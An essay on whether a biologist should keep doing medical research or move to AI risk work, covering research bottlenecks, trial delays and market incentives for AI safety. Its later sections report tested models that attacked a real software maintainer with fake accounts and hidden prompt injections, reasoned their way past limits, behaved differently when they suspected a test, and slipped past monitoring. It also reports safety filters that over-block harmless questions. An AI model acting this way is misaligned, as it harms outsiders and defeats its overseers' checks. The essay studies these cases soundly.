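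Andrew Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) did the same for trips to the stars. People who expect faster ships may keep putting off the journey, since a later ship could overtake them. Kennedy called this an incentive trap, but found that there is a best time to leave for a given rate of growth. For a trip of six light years and growth of 1.4% a year, Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes a wait of about 635 years and then a journey of 145 years.

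If ships double their speed once a century, the astronomers' rule gives almost the same journey time, 144 years (100/ln 2). That rate of doubling fits 1.4% annual growth in available energy, because quadrupling the energy only doubles the speed. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers light-driven sails that could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. At Kennedy's rate of progress, a trip that short is far below the threshold, so waiting for a better sail would be pointless.

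In general, the threshold is one divided by the continuous rate at which the work speeds up. If laboratory methods get 5% faster each year, the threshold is about 20 years, and the biologist's project is a borderline case. But only the work that speeds up should be compared with the threshold. If 12 of the project's 20 years are spent following patients, which takes just as long whenever it begins, only the 8 years of laboratory work count, and the biologist should start now.

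Kennedy assumed steady growth and warned against counting on anything more. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, reproduces a passage in which he writes that it would be wrong to delay departure in the hope of a breakthrough. Someone who waits for powerful AI is also delaying in the hope of a breakthrough, though with better evidence than Kennedy's travellers would have had.

Suppose AI arrives in year A and then works ten times as fast as the biologist. A project that would take the biologist N years finishes in year A + N/10 if everyone waits for the AI. The 20-year project would then finish in year 5 if AI comes in 2030 and in year 15 if it comes in 2040, so waiting is faster in both cases. The choice is harder for a six-year project. If everyone waits, it finishes in year 3.6 if AI comes in 2030, but in year 13.6 if AI comes in 2040, and the biologist could have finished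 it in year 6.

### Three conditions for waiting

It made sense for the astronomers to wait before starting their calculation because computers would get faster without their help, nobody needed the answer in the meantime, and they could not move a half-finished calculation to a newer machine once they had spent their fixed budget. None of these conditions fully holds for research.

**The tool improves without you.** This is mostly true of AI in general, because a whole industry is improving it. It is less true of AI's abilities in a particular field, which may depend on earlier human work, as they did with Navier–Stokes. One biologist waiting would make little difference, but if all biologists waited, AI would have less research to build on when it arrived.

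**Waiting can cause losses.** The wait calculation compares only finishing dates, which suits a computation that is useless until it is complete. A medical project may help some patients before it is finished, and people who die during the wait do not benefit from a faster finish. Some research material also disappears over time. A linguist who wants to record a language with six elderly speakers should go this year, however good AI will be at analysing grammar in 2030.

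Delay lowers the return on research even if deaths are not counted. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the health gains from British heart research were worth a return of 9% a year, assuming a 17-year lag. The estimate rises to 13% with a 10-year lag and falls to 6% with a 25-year lag. On the other hand, the biologist could work on AI risk while waiting, and the calculation also leaves out the value of that work.

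**You can't hand the work over halfway.** This condition is essential for Kennedy's (2013) travellers, whose technology stays the same after they leave while their supplies run down. Research is usually much easier to pass on, because the next person can read the papers and use the samples. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* raised the possibility of getting a vaccine in 17 months instead of 17 years. The first vaccines arrived even sooner, partly because their makers could draw on years of research into related viruses and RNA vaccines.

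If AI can take over the biologist's project A years from now, starting now always finishes the project sooner than waiting. The biologist will have done A years of work by then, which an AI working at 10 times human speed would need A/10 years to do. So starting now saves about four months if AI arrives in 2030, and a little over a year if it arrives in 2040. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, it saves only 11 days and about seven weeks, respectively.

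That is a small gain for three or 13 years of someone's career, so a project can bring the cure forward and still be a poor use of the biologist's time. Those years are better spent on something that AI can't speed up. For example, if patients need ten years of follow-up and the biologist enrols them three years before the AI arrives, the cure comes three full years sooner.

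## Limits on how fast AI can deliver cures and other solutions

A bottleneck is an input other than intelligence that limits how fast a problem gets solved, such as ten years of following patients. According to Premise 2, AI will solve most of the problems in medicine, energy and farming whatever we contribute now. If bottlenecks delay those solutions long enough, what we contribute now still matters. People who know medicine well disagree about how long the delay might be.

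### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five things that can keep the returns low. Physical processes take time, and cells don't grow faster when a smarter scientist studies them. Some questions need data that nobody has, so a superintelligent particle physicist with today's measurements might do little better than today's physicists. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments can hold back progress, as they did with nuclear power, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of those limits. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

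All of these limits except the laws of physics can loosen with time. AI might invent a test in cells that replaces one in live animals, or help a country set up trials with less bureaucracy. Amodei therefore expects the limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to work around more and more of them later.

He thinks the returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are usually new ways of measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the part of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize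 they could edit genes with it. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, which means many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, though the average speed is similar. The time span matters because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time, so very few rounds fit into a single year.

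The CRISPR example is a little weaker than it looks, because some of the 25 years went to collecting data that a smarter biologist in 1990 would also have needed. In 2005 biologists worked out what the odd stretches of bacterial DNA were for by matching them to viral DNA, which they could do only because others had sequenced the viruses.

Several readers of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong thought he was far too cautious. One complained that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Another asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them, when AI would put far more thought into them than our civilisation has put into any topic. Amodei argues in a footnote that AI probably will build better AI, but that the other limits will blunt the effect. He also thinks the pace he describes is probably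 close to the most society can absorb. His critics may well be right that shortcuts exist, but the biologist's decision depends on timing, and it is hard to predict when someone will find a shortcut that nobody has thought of yet.

### How slow steps hold up fast ones

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, tried to replace such guesses with measurements. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. From these they estimated that the AI of mid-2025 could roughly double the speed of research, and that a much more advanced AI could do physical tasks up to 25 times faster and thinking tasks up to 100 times faster. They then split a project into work that can speed up and time that can't shrink, such as waiting for tumours to grow:

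total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + fixed time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of experiments, three of which are fixed by biology.

| | Thinking | Experiments that can speed up | Fixed time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | 36 months |
| Everything 2× faster | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Thinking 100×, experiments 25× | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 |

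The project finishes ten times faster. The three fixed months were 8% of the original time and are now 83% of the new total, so an even smarter AI would save almost no more time.

The large speed-ups come mostly from narrow tasks in favourable conditions. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Another figure comes from a doctoral student's anecdote about using robots to repeat years of work in a week. The project in the example ends with a published paper rather than a treatment.

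Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the higher figures. Seven thought them too high for coming up with hypotheses, and seven thought them too high for running experiments. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit progress at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit. The sample is small, and AI's results in mathematics since then make the doubts about hypotheses less convincing. Those results don't weaken the doubts about experiments, because mathematical proofs don't require physical experiments.

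If the biologist's 20-year project consists of 8 years in the laboratory and 12 years of following patients, it would still take 12.1 years even if AI did all the laboratory work 100 times faster. An AI that arrived in 2030 and began from scratch would finish in 2042, five years before a biologist who starts in 2027. An AI that arrived in 2040 would finish in 2052, five years after the biologist.

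#### A whole field

A field can move faster than any one of its projects, because researchers can run many projects side by side. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this by treating research as a large set of tasks. Overall progress in the model is a kind of average in which the worst-performed tasks count most. In the main version, which uses the harmonic mean, even an infinitely capable AI could speed up progress by at most

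1 / (ρ × (1 − s))²

where s is the share of research spending that now goes on things other than labour, about a third, and ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still have to do. The square is there because researchers can move the money they save on automated tasks to the remaining ones.

If AI only improves the tasks that machines already do, ρ is 1 and the speed-up is limited to 2.25 times. The limit rises to 4 times if AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 times if it takes over half, and 225 times if it takes over 90%. However capable the AI is, a tenfold speed-up like Amodei's is therefore impossible in this model unless AI takes over slightly more than half of what human researchers do now.

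The model's results depend heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones uses the harmonic mean partly because an earlier study of hundreds of fields found bottlenecks of about that strength in the median field. That study looked at differences between people in a team, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when machines improve. Jones also gives an example from economics. A computer now does in a minute a calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but our understanding of economics hasn't improved nearly as much.

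Amodei's forecast could still pass this test. He imagines an AI that plans and directs nearly everything biologists do, and the researchers Hebenstreit's team consulted said thinking took up 73% of their project time. But even if biology as a whole moved ten times faster, a patient might still have to wait for a 12-year study of the particular treatment they need.

### Finding a drug and testing it

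AI has already shortened the early part of drug development. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, one company reported taking 18 months to get from discovery to a preclinical candidate for lung scarring, instead of the usual five or six years or more. A preclinical candidate is a compound that nobody has yet tested in people. DiMasi estimates that clinical testing and approval take about eight years.

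AI also helps to design new proteins. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Jacob Trefethen quotes the Nobel laureate David Baker, whose institute has used AI to design molecules that act on targets important in the disease. But a molecule that acts on its target can still be toxic or do nothing for the patient. Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen expects molecules designed with AI to succeed more often over time, but researchers will have to test them to find out.

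In the podcast episode *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Dattani and Trefethen describe two groups who seldom talk to each other. One group, common in San Francisco, thinks the body is knowable and that millions of AI scientists could learn what they need from a small number of experiments. The other, which includes most drug developers, sees side effects, expensive trials, manufacturing and health systems as the main obstacles, and finding the drug as the part where AI might help. Dattani is also fairly hopeful about discovery, but quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who remembers papers from 2003 that made it seem as if computers had solved protein docking, a problem researchers are still working on more than 20 years later.

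Dattani also points out that researchers still have to test promising drugs in cells, animals and people, and that only a fraction will work. If AI finds promising drugs faster than laboratories and hospitals can test them, the backlog of untested drugs will grow.

#### Will trials get faster too?

Amodei thinks clinical trials will get faster. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether patients are better off. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, and he estimates that a good drug could take about a year from start to finish.

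In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replies that making a drug more likely to succeed doesn't make its trial shorter. Her best example is osteoporosis, which thins the bones of many older women. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats without ovaries, and the results predict those in humans so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and depend partly on chance, so to show that a drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

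Osteoporosis drugs are strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't make trials quick or attract money. They are weaker evidence against Amodei, because he expects drugs to be much more effective as well as more likely to succeed in trials. A drug that prevented 90% of fractures could be tested on less than a tenth as many patients as one that prevented 30%, because its effect would be clear after far fewer fractures. But its makers would still need five years to show that it was safe after five years of use. Treatments for ageing would be even harder to test quickly, because the benefit that matters is staying healthy for decades.

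Teslo also points out that small early trials show how a drug behaves in a human body, which researchers can't learn any other way. AI needs that data to design better drugs, but most of today's systems learn from data on cells and animals instead. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes a similar point about the diseases of old age. Cancer and Alzheimer's have no cause as simple as the single faulty molecule behind sickle cell anaemia, and data on such diseases accumulates only as fast as people age.

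A reader on the website of Asimov Press, Teslo's publisher, objected that today's slow trials are a poor guide to a world that has compressed a century of science into a decade. Lab-grown organs or better simulations might replace many trials. John von Neumann, a mathematician who never discovered a drug, helped invent the computer, which has contributed to the discovery of many.

Simulations may eventually replace trials in patients. But before regulators trust a simulation, someone has to check its predictions against patients, which means at least one more round of slow trials. The first cures that AI finds will therefore probably take years to reach people, even if later ones don't.

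### Problems that are not short of ideas

Some problems would remain even if every trial took a week. The AI critic Gary Marcus borrows an example from the physician Emilia Javorsky. Doctors have to use a new antibiotic sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so the drug makes little money. Even if AI could design excellent antibiotics, companies might not want to sell them.

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) suggests that AI looks most useful where the main thing missing is information, such as a diagnosis, a weather forecast or a vaccine design. Its value is much less clear where the obstacle is a lack of infrastructure, a weak health service or a political fight over who gets what.

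Malaria is partly an information problem, because the parasites evolve resistance to drugs and we keep needing new ones. Dattani and Trefethen describe how the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou found the malaria drug artemisinin by searching through more than 2,000 traditional recipes, testing dozens and isolating the substance that worked. AI could do that reading quickly and suggest much better candidates. But mosquito nets already work, and children die because they don't have them. A new vaccine would also need refrigerators, trained staff and someone to pay for it. Rethink Priorities expects AI drug companies to keep favouring profitable diseases unless governments or donors give them a reason not to. AI therefore reduces the value of designing a malaria vaccine much more than the value of working out how to get vaccines to remote villages.

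Missing information is less of an obstacle to ending factory farming. Farmers already know how to keep hens without cages, and the remaining obstacles are mainly prices, habits and laws. For this reason, Clatterbuck suggested that AI may not help much with the problem. AI might still help by making meat grown from cells cheaper than meat from animals. That would be a big change, but people would have to be willing to eat it and governments would have to allow it. Italy and Florida have already banned its sale. AI could also make factory farms more profitable. The prospect of powerful AI probably reduces the value of winning a cage ban this year much less than it reduces the value of designing a vaccine.

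The outlook for poverty as a whole is worse than premise 2 implies. Rethink Priorities warns that AI could help authoritarian governments watch their citizens cheaply, and that automation in rich countries could remove the low-wage advantage that let poorer countries grow by exporting manufactured goods. Better crops and medicines would help those countries, but might not make up for these harms.

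Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that the world economy is too small and lacks the infrastructure for transformative medicine, so better medical research alone won't let people live past 120. The post appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work in general and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. If they are right, AI will contribute most to health through economic growth, which is a stronger argument for capability acceleration than for medical AI. The most ambitious cures would also have to wait while AI builds up the economy, so AI would be less competition for the biologist.

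### What a delay does to the numbers

Moving a cure from year 20 to year 18 was worth 0.30 expected years in the earlier example, with its 10% yearly chance of an AI cure or a catastrophe. That assumed that patients get the cure on the day AI finds it. Suppose instead that trials and rollout take another eight years and, for the moment, that there is no risk of catastrophe, so that the whole 10% is the chance of AI finding the cure. Then AI can't help any patients before year 8, and after that S(t) = exp(−(t − 8)/10). The expected years gained become

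10 × (e^−1.0 − e^−1.2) = 10 × (0.3679 − 0.3012) = 0.67.

So the biologist's project keeps 33% of its value instead of 15%. The result for other delays is:

| Years between AI finding a cure and patients getting it | Expected years gained | Share of the possible 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 1 (Amodei's figure for a good drug) | 0.33 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 15 | 1.34 | 67% |

If Amodei is right about trials, they hardly strengthen the biologist's case. But if the delay is 15 years, which is conceivable for a treatment that must be tested over decades, AI removes only a third of the project's value.

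Trials delay a cure but not a catastrophe, so adding back the risk of catastrophe changes the result. An optimist who expects a 9% yearly chance that AI finds the cure and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe gets 0.62 expected years from the eight-year delay. A pessimist who expects a 1% chance of the cure and a 9% risk of catastrophe gets 0.32. Without the delay, both put the same value on the treatment.

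### Working on the bottleneck itself

Even with the eight-year delay, AI takes away two thirds of the project's value. But work to shorten the delay can become more valuable because AI is coming.

Suppose hospitals have room to test 100 new drugs a year and 10% of them work, which Teslo gives as the current success rate for drugs entering trials. Patients then get ten new drugs a year. If AI improved the candidates so that half of them worked, patients would get 50 from the same number of trials. Room for one more trial would yield half a drug on average instead of a tenth, making it five times as valuable. A biologist who found one more candidate of the same quality wouldn't increase the number of new drugs patients get each year, because it would have to wait for a trial.

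Shortening trials looks good for a similar reason. If reformers cut the eight years to seven, a cure reaches patients a year earlier whether a person or an AI found it. Leaving catastrophe aside, that is more than the biologist's gain of 0.67 years. It also applies to every drug that goes through the same system, so the reform is worth more if AI finds more cures.

Teslo describes two reforms of this kind. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, without a second scientific review. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that sites there can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as sites in the United States. She also suggests finding measurements that reliably predict whether a drug will help, so that trials don't have to wait for the final outcome. An osteoporosis trial, for example, could measure bone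 density instead of counting fractures. Getting bone density through the approval process for such measures took 12 years, mainly because the trial data was scattered among companies and nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit all of them.

Faster trials would also change which diseases attract money. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept early measurements in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. Without reforms to speed up trials, AI may produce far more drugs for diseases with quick trials than for others.

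Data is another bottleneck that people can work on now. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that Amodei's forecast won't come true unless biologists get much better at running experiments quickly and collecting good datasets. Dattani similarly argues that many rare diseases should be good targets for AI because they have a single cause, but that hardly anyone has collected the data that would reveal it.

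The OpenAI Foundation is already spending money this way. Trefethen describes its grants for open Alzheimer's datasets, blood tests that track the disease and trials of treatments whose patents have expired, as well as AI-designed drugs. One of those treatments is the older shingles vaccine, which may protect against dementia. No company has much reason to pay for the trial, since competitors could sell the same product.

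Some bottlenecks aren't worth spending a career on. If AI produces hundreds of profitable drugs, companies will have a strong incentive to build factories for them, so someone who works on manufacturing today may only be doing what others would soon do anyway. If Amodei is right that AI will also find ways around slow trials, a trial reform that takes ten years to pass may no longer be needed by then. The safest choices are projects that no company will fund and that nobody can speed up later. For example, a researcher who starts collecting blood samples from healthy 60-year-olds in 2027 will have ten years of samples in 2037, and an AI that arrives in 2035 couldn't collect the samples from earlier years.

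## Whether AI risks get solved without extra effort

Premise 3 is that market forces won't make powerful AI safe by themselves, and Amodei's remark about leverage depends on the same assumption. But companies don't want to sell products that disobey their customers, so market forces should produce some safety without extra effort.

### What a company gains and loses by being careful

An AI company loses business, and may have to pay damages, when its models delete files, invent facts or insult people. It therefore has roughly the same interest as everyone else in preventing these harms. It has much less reason to prevent a rare, enormous harm that falls mostly on people who aren't its customers. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality.

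Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can delay a new model for more testing. The delay would cost it $5 billion in lost sales and cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so the delay is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion to them, or $1 billion, and they do better without it. But if we value each of the world's eight billion lives at only $10,000, the delay is worth $80 billion, 16 times what it costs.

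The people who run the company would die too, so they have a non-financial reason to be cautious, but competition weakens it. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model a month later, a company that holds its own model back loses sales and delays the danger by only a month. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't help either, because no one would survive to bring one.

Amodei gives examples in a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors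 sometimes advertise that their own filters are looser.

A company will sometimes pay for safety voluntarily, but the filters hurt Anthropic commercially. Calvin also points out that the latest version of Anthropic's main safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei says the company needs the flexibility. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it would like every company to have to do. You would expect that separation if some precautions are too expensive for a company to take when its rivals don't.

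### Failures that customers don't notice

Customers readily abandon AI products that fail often and in front of them. If a coding agent keeps breaking a program, the program's owner will switch to another agent. Customers are much less likely to switch because an agent finished their task by harming a stranger, or because a model misbehaves in a situation that comes up once in ten million conversations.

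Some failures could happen before there is a product to sell, so customers wouldn't see them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing. In the filing, Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that a misbehaving model could damage the training of later ones, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use and may miss subtle cases.

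Demand might even make some hidden failures more likely. People pay for agents that finish difficult jobs without asking for help, and an agent trained to be that persistent may also learn to ignore limits that get in its way.

### The case that safety comes by default

80,000 Hours, in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, urges most of its readers to consider working on the problem, but it also lists what it considers the best arguments against worrying. These include that people design AI systems and have strong incentives to make them safe, that AI may turn out to be easy to steer, and that many earlier fears about technology were exaggerated or fairly easy to deal with. John Strand, who owns a security firm, calls models that go rogue "an actual business risk" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. That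 risk grows as customers let agents do more work unsupervised, so customers should become willing to pay more for reliability.

Serious misbehaviour also seems to be rare. After learning that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four break-ins the company already knew about and nothing else as bad. But in most of those records, the model probably had no chance to break into anything. The first stage of the search also flagged only 9.2 million records for closer review, which Claude itself carried out.

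Law could fix part of the competition problem, because a rule that binds everyone doesn't put the careful company at a disadvantage. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but requiring a company to publish a framework is much weaker than requiring it to meet a standard. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version. Later laws can also undo earlier ones. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law, and when it leaked, Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

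Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues more generally for calm. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They find that new risks usually closely resemble old ones, and that remedies are more readily available than either alarmed people or their critics think.

They may be right, at least about hacking. But nuclear power and factory smoke became safer because engineers, campaigners and regulators worked on them for decades. Their success suggests that AI risks can be solved, which is as much a reason for the biologist to switch as a reason not to. The choice depends on whether enough people are already doing the equivalent work for AI.

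Some people inside AI companies think the risks won't get solved without extra effort. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, says that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules won't be enough without a change of culture (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). A year earlier, two nonprofits also gave companies low ratings for how well they managed catastrophic risks. The best company, Anthropic, got a C+ from one and 35 out of 100 from the other, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025).

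### METR on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's makers did not intend, the report makes four main claims. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm secretly, and the bad behaviour that Anthropic knows about should do little damage. Severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but has escaped notice is very unlikely. Monitoring and security would probably stop much of whatever remained.

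In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later concluded that it was "low", so the company's estimate rose during a year in which its products became much more useful.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

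Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

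The review doesn't show that Anthropic's models are secretly dangerous. But if they are safe mostly because they are limited, that safety will disappear as they improve, and powerful AI is by definition much less limited. For AI to stay safe by default, the other two protections, training and safeguards, would have to improve at least as fast as capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

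### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the model's usual hacking safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

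In the worst run, it tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run. Agents on long tasks keep summaries of their earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

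After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still attacked every time, even with all 16 additions.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who uses such an assistant would have them too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favours finishing the task too strongly, but they didn't have enough information about the training to be sure.

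They also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. This is how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The fall after Mythos 5 is the best evidence in this debate that safety improves as companies release new models. OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction as they became more capable. Even the zero for GPT-5.5 isn't very reassuring, because its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles. The same was true of Mythos 5, whereas the later Claude models mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its responses correctly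 stated that the simulator's results were made up.

The later Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, although Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 is no better than Mythos 5 and attacks in 60% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, but never when it does. Its overall rate would be 0.3% only if it suspected a test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down, but it seems more likely that some of the improvement is real.

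How much of the apparent improvement in safety is real may depend on the situation. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so 0 to 13% of the time (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). In AISI's replays, which began with the malicious code almost ready to submit, six of the seven models often went ahead even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Perhaps a model that wouldn't start an attack will still finish one. Anthropic has warned that calling a model safer than the last one only means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

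All these experiments involve hacking exercises with safeguards off, and trying to sabotage a software project is a long way from existential catastrophe. Still, the market handles this kind of failure badly. The victim wasn't a customer, and a government institute discovered the attack. Anthropic's monitoring might not have caught it, because the record looks innocent when a model has reasoned its way into treating a real target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the company's monitor would probably have missed an earlier case for that reason.

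Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) within a month of AISI's disclosure. It attributed the failures to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and poor security. The company also stopped running many tests that gave models internet access. So companies do fix embarrassing problems, but only after someone finds them.

### How neglected the work is

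In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, and put the fund's total at £27 million. The US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has an annual budget of more than $40 billion, roughly a thousand times the Alignment Project's total.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, since it sets one small fund against a giant agency. The £27 million leaves out AI companies' safety teams, charitable grants for other projects and all policy work. The medical figure includes a lot of basic biology that isn't aimed at any treatment, but leaves out spending by drug companies and every other country.

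It is hard to say how many people work on AI risk because it is unclear who should count. A narrow count would include only people whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, while a broad one would add everyone who makes models more reliable, which might include much of the industry. By the narrow count, the field is clearly tiny next to medicine. 80,000 Hours makes a similar comparison with climate change, which attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while AI misuse and loss of control get far fewer people and resources.

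Some parts of the field are very small. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell, another of the security experts in Global Security Mag, objects that the team has only six people, who will have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners. A seventh researcher could presumably check things that nobody has time for now.

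A neglected field is more likely to have easy gains left, but some fields are neglected because progress is impossible, as with perpetual motion machines. If aligning powerful AI is impossibly hard, or companies ignore what researchers tell them, AI risk research may be achieving little, and expanding it wouldn't achieve much more.

### What one more researcher can change

Some safety measures do change how models behave. In one version of the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that already contained the 16 clues. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), instead of every time. That is a big effect for a short piece of text, but the remaining rate is still alarming after an explicit prohibition. In real use, someone would also have to know in advance what to prohibit. The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is larger and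 needed no such warning. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which changes in training produced it, or how much of it is due to the newer model recognising tests.

The biologist's contribution is harder to estimate. Suppose 2,000 people work on risk reduction and doubling their number would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each newcomer would then cut it by an average of 0.0005 points, or five in a million. The one-point figure is a guess, and if the true figure is 0.01 points, each newcomer's effect is a hundred times smaller. If the biologist takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, most of the gain disappears too.

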